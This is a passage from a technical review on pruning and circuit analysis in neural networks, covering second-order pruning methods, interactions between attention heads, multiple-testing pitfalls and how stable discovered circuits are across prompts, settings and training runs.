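Le Cun, Denker and Solla introduced Optimal Brain Damage in 1990 as an alternative to deleting the smallest weights. It scores each weight by ½ H_ii w_i² and ignores the off-diagonal terms of the Hessian H. Hassibi and Stork note in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning* (1992) that it ignores these terms only to simplify the computation. Their own method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps them.

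In EITHER, omitting the off-diagonal entries of H leads to a wrong prediction. If the pathways have strengths x and y, both 1 in the intact network, the damage is (1 − x)(1 − y). In the intact network, the diagonal entries of H are 0 and the off-diagonal entry is 1, so the diagonal formula predicts no damage from deleting both pathways, while the full formula correctly predicts damage of 1. If any one of three pathways is enough, however, the damage is (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z). All second derivatives are then 0 in the intact network, so even the full formula predicts no damage from deleting all three pathways, although the actual damage is 1.

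Optimal Brain Surgeon also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for each deletion. *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025) gives the score for deleting weight m, and the change it makes to all weights:

score = ½ w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

change = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) × column m of H⁻¹

Suppose a neuron computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with both weights equal to 1, and the inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the loss is the average squared change in the neuron's output, its Hessian H with respect to the weights has 2 on the diagonal and 1.8 off it.

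1. Deleting either weight alone costs ½ × 2 × 1² = 1.
2. The diagonal formula predicts a cost of 2 for deleting both. The true cost is 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8, so the interaction is +1.8.
3. For Optimal Brain Surgeon, [H⁻¹]₁₁ is 2/0.76 = 2.63. The score for deleting w₁ is 0.5/2.63 = 0.19, and the adjustment raises w₂ from 1 to 1.9.

If w₂ were −1, the interaction would be −1.8. Deleting both weights would increase the loss by only 0.2, less than deleting either one alone, because their contributions mostly cancel.

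In this example, correlated activity determines the interaction exactly because a known linear sum connects the inputs to the output. The toy networks, by contrast, could have identical activity and different relations. The two contributions add, as in SUM, and the interaction arises because the loss squares the error, so its positive value does not mean that one weight backs up the other. The small loss increase of 0.19 depends on someone raising w₂, and in this respect it resembles the substitutability of attention heads.

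Including the off-diagonal terms clearly improved pruning on small networks. In a network trained on XOR, Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, always deleted the right weights, while Optimal Brain Damage and deleting the smallest weights sometimes removed the wrong ones. On three benchmark problems, networks pruned with Optimal Brain Surgeon needed 90%, 76% and 62% fewer weights than networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks weights during training.

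A language model's full Hessian is too large to compute, since 7 billion weights would give about 5 × 10^19 entries. *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* describes the usual solution of pruning one layer at a time while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. If X contains the layer's inputs on sample text, the Hessian is 2XᵀX, a table of how the inputs vary together. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) explains that in this setting the adjustment transfers a deleted input's contribution to remaining inputs that correlate with it.

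This simplification keeps only the interactions between weights that feed the same neuron. It therefore drops interactions between layers, such as the dependency of name movers on S-inhibition heads.

The quadratic formula can also be less accurate for large deletions, because the curvature can change as the weights change, as it did for the two redundant rows in DNABERT-2.

### Counting interactions between heads and layers

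Recent methods apply the same reasoning to larger parts of language models. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the error from pruning a layer as a sum of Q_ij over all pairs of deleted channels, including each channel paired with itself. It then searches greedily for a set of channels with a low total. To prune whole attention heads, the method sums the entries of Q for each pair of heads, which requires no further approximation.

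*CoCurve* (2026) estimates interactions across layers between attention heads and groups of MLP neurons. It uses the changes that ablations cause in the model's output, without testing every pair. A method like this would miss pairs like EITHER if it relied only on ablating one part at a time.

Pruning methods also use Shapley values, mostly for entire layers, because a model has few enough layers to sample many combinations of them. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) uses approximate Shapley values to choose which layers to delete, on the grounds that conventional rankings ignore how layers depend on one another. As in the example with a, b and u, two duplicate layers would share their credit, so both could still end up at the bottom of the ranking and be deleted. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the values to decide what share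 of each layer's weights to delete, so duplicate layers would both lose more weights, but neither would be removed entirely.

Butler and colleagues' experiment on Llama is direct evidence that accounting for interactions improves the choice of heads in a language model. Its result is consistent with that of the exhaustive search over sets of heads in one layer of a vision transformer. Neither experiment shows how much this would help across a whole language model, because the first covered three layers at a time and the second covered only one.

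### What a null result from one ablation shows

If ablating one component barely changes the output, the behaviour does not need that component on the prompts tested as long as the rest of the network is intact, so deleting it alone is safe for those prompts. The result also rules out a unique contribution to the measured output and excludes two of the toy networks, BOTH and SUM.

*Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) found that deleting a single head often preserved or even improved a language model's accuracy. It interprets this as significant redundancy, but deleting a head with no function would give the same result. The evidence for improvement is also weak, because the reported gains compare the single most favourable deletion with the intact model, and the best of many noisy scores would usually beat the baseline even if no deletion helped. The same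 study found that deleting head 3 of layer 0 reduced accuracy to near zero. An effect this large shows that the model depends on the head's output in some form.

A null result can also come from the measurement. Accuracy may stay the same while the correct answer's margin over the alternatives shrinks, effects on different prompts may cancel when averaged, and mean ablation leaves any constant output in place.

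Removing several components together can do damage even if removing each one alone does not, as EITHER shows. Even when removing two together does no damage, a third copy could still be compensating for their loss.

Singh and colleagues warn that researchers can wrongly dismiss components if they rely only on removing one at a time. In their network, checking for this error took eight more runs, each keeping a different head on its own. In larger models, a lone head may lack the inputs it needs, so researchers can instead remove the components most likely to do the same job and then repeat the original ablation, as in conditional co-ablation.

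## How stable the findings are across prompts, training runs and units of analysis

Much of the evidence on redundancy and dependency comes from attention heads in one released copy of GPT-2 small, tested on sentences from a few templates. Two heads that look redundant in these tests might not look redundant on other prompts or in a retrained copy of the model. The result can also change if researchers divide the same network into different components.

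### Averages over mixed prompts

Opposite relations on different prompts can cancel in an average, as in the earlier mixture of EITHER and BOTH, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't reveal this. Suppose the interaction between two heads is +0.5 on 50 prompts and −0.5 on another 50. The average is 0 with a standard error of 0.05, so the 95% interval is about −0.1 to +0.1. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, the interval shrinks to about ±0.01, and the heads look almost perfectly independent. The standard deviation would still reveal the mixture because it stays at 0.5. Separate averages for each template would too, if the two relations belong to different templates.

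The circuits found in a real model can differ between prompt templates. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, a patch based on another prompt's circuit was expected to make the model favour plural verbs but made it favour singular ones.

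### Thousands of tests at once

If no heads in GPT-2 small interact, testing all 10,296 pairs at the usual 5% level will still produce about 515 significant results. If 200 pairs do interact and the test detects 80% of them, it will find 160 real interactions and about 505 false ones, so about three quarters of the significant results will be false positives.

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. An interaction must then be about 4.6 standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of 2. An effect that only just passed the ordinary test needs about 5.4 times as many prompts to pass this one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls for new multiple-testing methods for studies that screen thousands of neurons.

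Selecting the strongest results also exaggerates effect sizes. Even if no pair interacted, the strongest of 10,296 measured interactions would typically lie about 4 standard errors from zero. Researchers who single out the strongest pair should therefore remeasure it on new prompts.

### Variation between discovered circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effects used in circuit discovery vary across prompts. When they computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the same effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

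They then repeated the whole search on varied sets of prompts, using GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. The table gives averages over models and tasks.

| Variation in the prompts | Jaccard overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled with replacement (bootstrap) | 0.561 | 44% |
| Newly generated datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

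The rows are not fully comparable. The paraphrasing test left out verb agreement, a task on which the instruction-tuned Llama's circuits disagreed with the model on about 75% of prompts. Resampling old prompts also changed the circuits more than generating new prompts did, which is odd because the two should cause similar variation if the datasets are the same size. Some other difference in set-up may be responsible.

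The search settings also affected which circuit was found. For year comparison in the instruction-tuned Llama, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that had only three in common, although both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts. For IOI, seven settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 connections, but all of them disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits fail at the task, the differences among them are not evidence that IOI has several valid circuits.

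Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability due to noisy estimates from *non-identifiability*, which means that several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that noise causes some of the instability. The standard method scores a connection by multiplying its average gradient by the total change in its activation. Their method multiplies the gradient at each step by the change at that step, then adds the results. Suppose an activation rises by 3 while the gradient is 2, then by 1 while the gradient is 0. The average gradient is 1 and the total change is 4, so the standard score is 1 × 4 = 4, but the activation contributed 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. Circuits found with the corrected score overlapped at least as much across resampled datasets as those found with the standard score, and often more. The differences between templates remained after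 the correction.

### Retraining the same network

Two training runs of the same architecture start from different random weights, and head 3 in one run has no particular connection to head 3 in the other. To compare runs, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads by where they attend. They trained 26 versions of small GPT-style models, with 50 runs for each version of 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 runs for each 12-layer version. For every head in one reference run, they did the following:

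1. Compute the cosine similarity between its attention map and that of every head in the same layer of another run, averaged over 100 prompts.
2. Keep the highest of these averages.
3. Repeat for all the other runs and average the results.

In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, average head stability was 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was generally near the middle. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient update, made heads in the deeper models more stable with almost no change in prediction quality.

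Stability also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, but some of the drop may come from how similarity is measured. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree there. If one head always attends to the current token and another to the previous one, this forced agreement alone gives them a similarity of 1/n on a prompt of n tokens, which is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50.

Bali and colleagues measured redundancy within a layer as the average similarity between the attention maps of heads in the same run, which doesn't account for the heads' outputs. Middle layers had the least redundancy by this definition and the lowest stability. These results partly overlap, because if all heads in a layer attend alike, any of them will closely match a head in another run. Several heads may also match the same counterpart, so a pair of duplicates in one run and a single head in another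 can both score perfectly. High stability therefore doesn't show that a redundant pair exists in every run.

Bali and colleagues zeroed each head of the reference run and correlated the damage with the head's stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy, with a negative overall trend. They conclude that unstable heads become more important in later layers. With 8 heads in a layer, chance alone gives such correlations a standard deviation of almost 0.4. Redundancy is another possible explanation, because a head with close copies in its layer will tend to be stable, and removing it alone will do little damage.

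They also found the residual stream more stable than the heads, which would mean that different sets of heads can produce similar totals. The comparison is not fully direct, because they measured the stream with CKA, which ignores rotations, and the heads with the cosine similarity of attention maps.

### Computations spread over heads, and heads with several jobs

Attention heads can divide work differently and still produce the same total in the residual stream. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) tests this on transformers trained to predict sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. Each factor has its own directions in the stream, orthogonal to those of the others. The task fixes only the heads' summed output for each factor. Some heads specialised in one factor, some shared a factor with other heads, and some handled several factors.

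The sum does not determine this, as two small networks illustrate. Suppose factor X requires weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on two earlier tokens, and factor Y requires 0.8 and 0.2.

| Network | Head | Attention to the two tokens | Strength written to X | Strength written to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Specialised | 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
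| Shared | 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the shared network, the weights for X are the average of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which is (0.5, 0.5), so both networks write identical vectors. But removing head 1 destroys only X in the specialised network, while in the shared network it destroys Y and damages X. The paper's measure, effective subspace attention, combines attention with what the heads write to each factor's directions. It therefore recovers a regular pattern even when no single attention map is interpretable.

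Researchers have found good examples of heads with several jobs in a deployed language model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Haiku 3.5 with a tool that displays a head's behaviour across varied text. Earlier work at Anthropic had identified one early head as part of the mechanism that tracks line width. The head also attends from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer has split 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Its internal activations formed separate clusters for these three behaviours. Another head, previously known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, seems to have one broader job of retrieving whatever content is relevant next, though Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced.

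The researchers know of no confirmed case in a real language model where a single attention feature is spread over several heads that can be interpreted only together. The controlled experiments show that training can produce such sharing, but they don't measure how common it is in language models.

An attention head's relation to another head can differ from one behaviour to the next. It might be redundant with that head for joining split words but unrelated to it for line width, so a claim of redundancy has to specify the behaviour. Heads that look like duplicates on an attention map may also each copy information that the others don't. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that heads with previous-token behaviour read from parts of the residual stream that overlap no more than expected by chance.

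### Splitting one head in two

Dividing the same computation into different components can create a relation between them. For example, splitting an attention head into two heads that attend exactly as it did, each with half of its output matrix, leaves the network's function unchanged, and the activity of the two halves is perfectly correlated. If the original head's signal is necessary for an output of 1, the relation between the halves depends only on how the output responds to half the signal.

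| Output | Damage without one half | Damage without both | Interaction | Apparent relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the signal | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Additive, as in SUM |
| Intact if at least half the signal remains | 0 | 1 | +1 | Redundant, as in EITHER |
| Intact only with the full signal | 1 | 1 | −1 | Dependent, as in BOTH |

The first two rows can describe the same network, measured once by its logits and once by its top answer. The interaction still correctly predicts what happens when someone removes the halves, but it doesn't show how many separate computations the network performs. Removing both halves causes damage of 1 in every row, the same as removing the original head. Results for a whole group therefore depend less on the choice of unit than results for its members.

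### Several circuits for one behaviour

A task can have more than one circuit, although talk of "the" circuit assumes that there is only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that, in small networks, several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour and one circuit can have several interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subgraphs that both solve IOI with perfect accuracy but overlap by only 4.1%.

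Low overlap could mean that the model has several mechanisms or that the search finds different parts of one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models. They drew tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and ran the search three times per model for each band and a control, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands and between repeated runs. But connections found in only one band also improved performance in the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues suggest that a greedy search has to choose among interchangeable connections, and that small changes in the input can change which ones it selects.

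In a positive control, small transformers were trained to follow two rules that used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. Evaluating a circuit with every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, inflated its measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that the circuit identified for IOI in GPT-2 small varied with the search method, ablation, metric and other settings. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Among these, the two most common results were a large circuit mostly in early layers (41%) and a sparse circuit mostly in late layers (28%). Even when two circuits were the same size, their main layers differed in 27% of pairs.

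The median overlap of 4% is less informative because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A 10-connection circuit that lies entirely within a 10,000-connection one has a Jaccard overlap of 0.1%. By the paper's counts, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, and this size difference alone limits the overlap in those pairs to at most 4%.

Mahale also argues that the circuits are not interchangeable, because they answered different prompts correctly. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right about half the time. There is little reason to expect circuits that barely perform the task to succeed on the same prompts. Makou and colleagues' evidence for interchangeability is stronger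 because they tested whether connections from one condition worked in another, though they varied far fewer settings.

Alternative sets can also arise without redundancy when researchers record only whether the answer changes. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked small language models questions such as who killed the father of The Lion King's main character. Copying in the values of 12 selected neurons from a question about the main character often changed the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so.

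Suppose 12 neurons each shift the margin by 1, independently of the others. If the model's initial margin is 3.5, any four neurons change the answer, so the 12 can be split into three separate groups that each change it. If the margin is 7.5, changing the answer takes eight neurons, so any two sets that do it must overlap. The results follow this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 with a larger margin, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data. The measured effects were also close to additive, so many of these alternative subsets may be SUM with a threshold.

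### Checks on a claimed relation

A researcher can estimate a confidence interval for an interaction by resampling the prompts with replacement and recalculating the interaction each time, keeping the four runs for each prompt together. If prompts share templates, the researcher should resample whole templates, or the interval will be too narrow for claims about new phrasings. For circuits, the search has to be rerun on each resample. Méloux and colleagues propose at least 100 resamples and, tentatively, an average overlap above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable.

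Random controls should match the selected components in number, layer and size of effect, as the matched sets for the name movers did. They should also include many draws, because a single random set does not show how much such sets vary. In Mahale's comparison, the result reversed when only circuits of the same size were compared. Conclusions from discovered circuits changed more often than those from random ones across all circuit sizes (73% of pairs compared with 68%), but less often among circuits of the same size (27% compared with 42%).

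A second type of ablation can reveal an error that even a good random control misses. In another experiment, Yavuz zeroed 12 neurons in a model answering questions about capital cities. The margin fell by 27% (95% interval 26% to 30%), while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activation on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model needed. There was no sign that it removed information about a particular city.

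"More than one seed" can refer to the choice of prompts or to the training run. Mahale's seeds changed only the prompts, so the small variation across them does not show how much the results would vary with retraining. To test whether a redundant pair recurs, researchers would have to find heads with the same roles in several trained copies of a model and repeat the joint ablation in each. They could do this without training new models, because Bali and colleagues have released the weights of theirs, about 1,200 in all.
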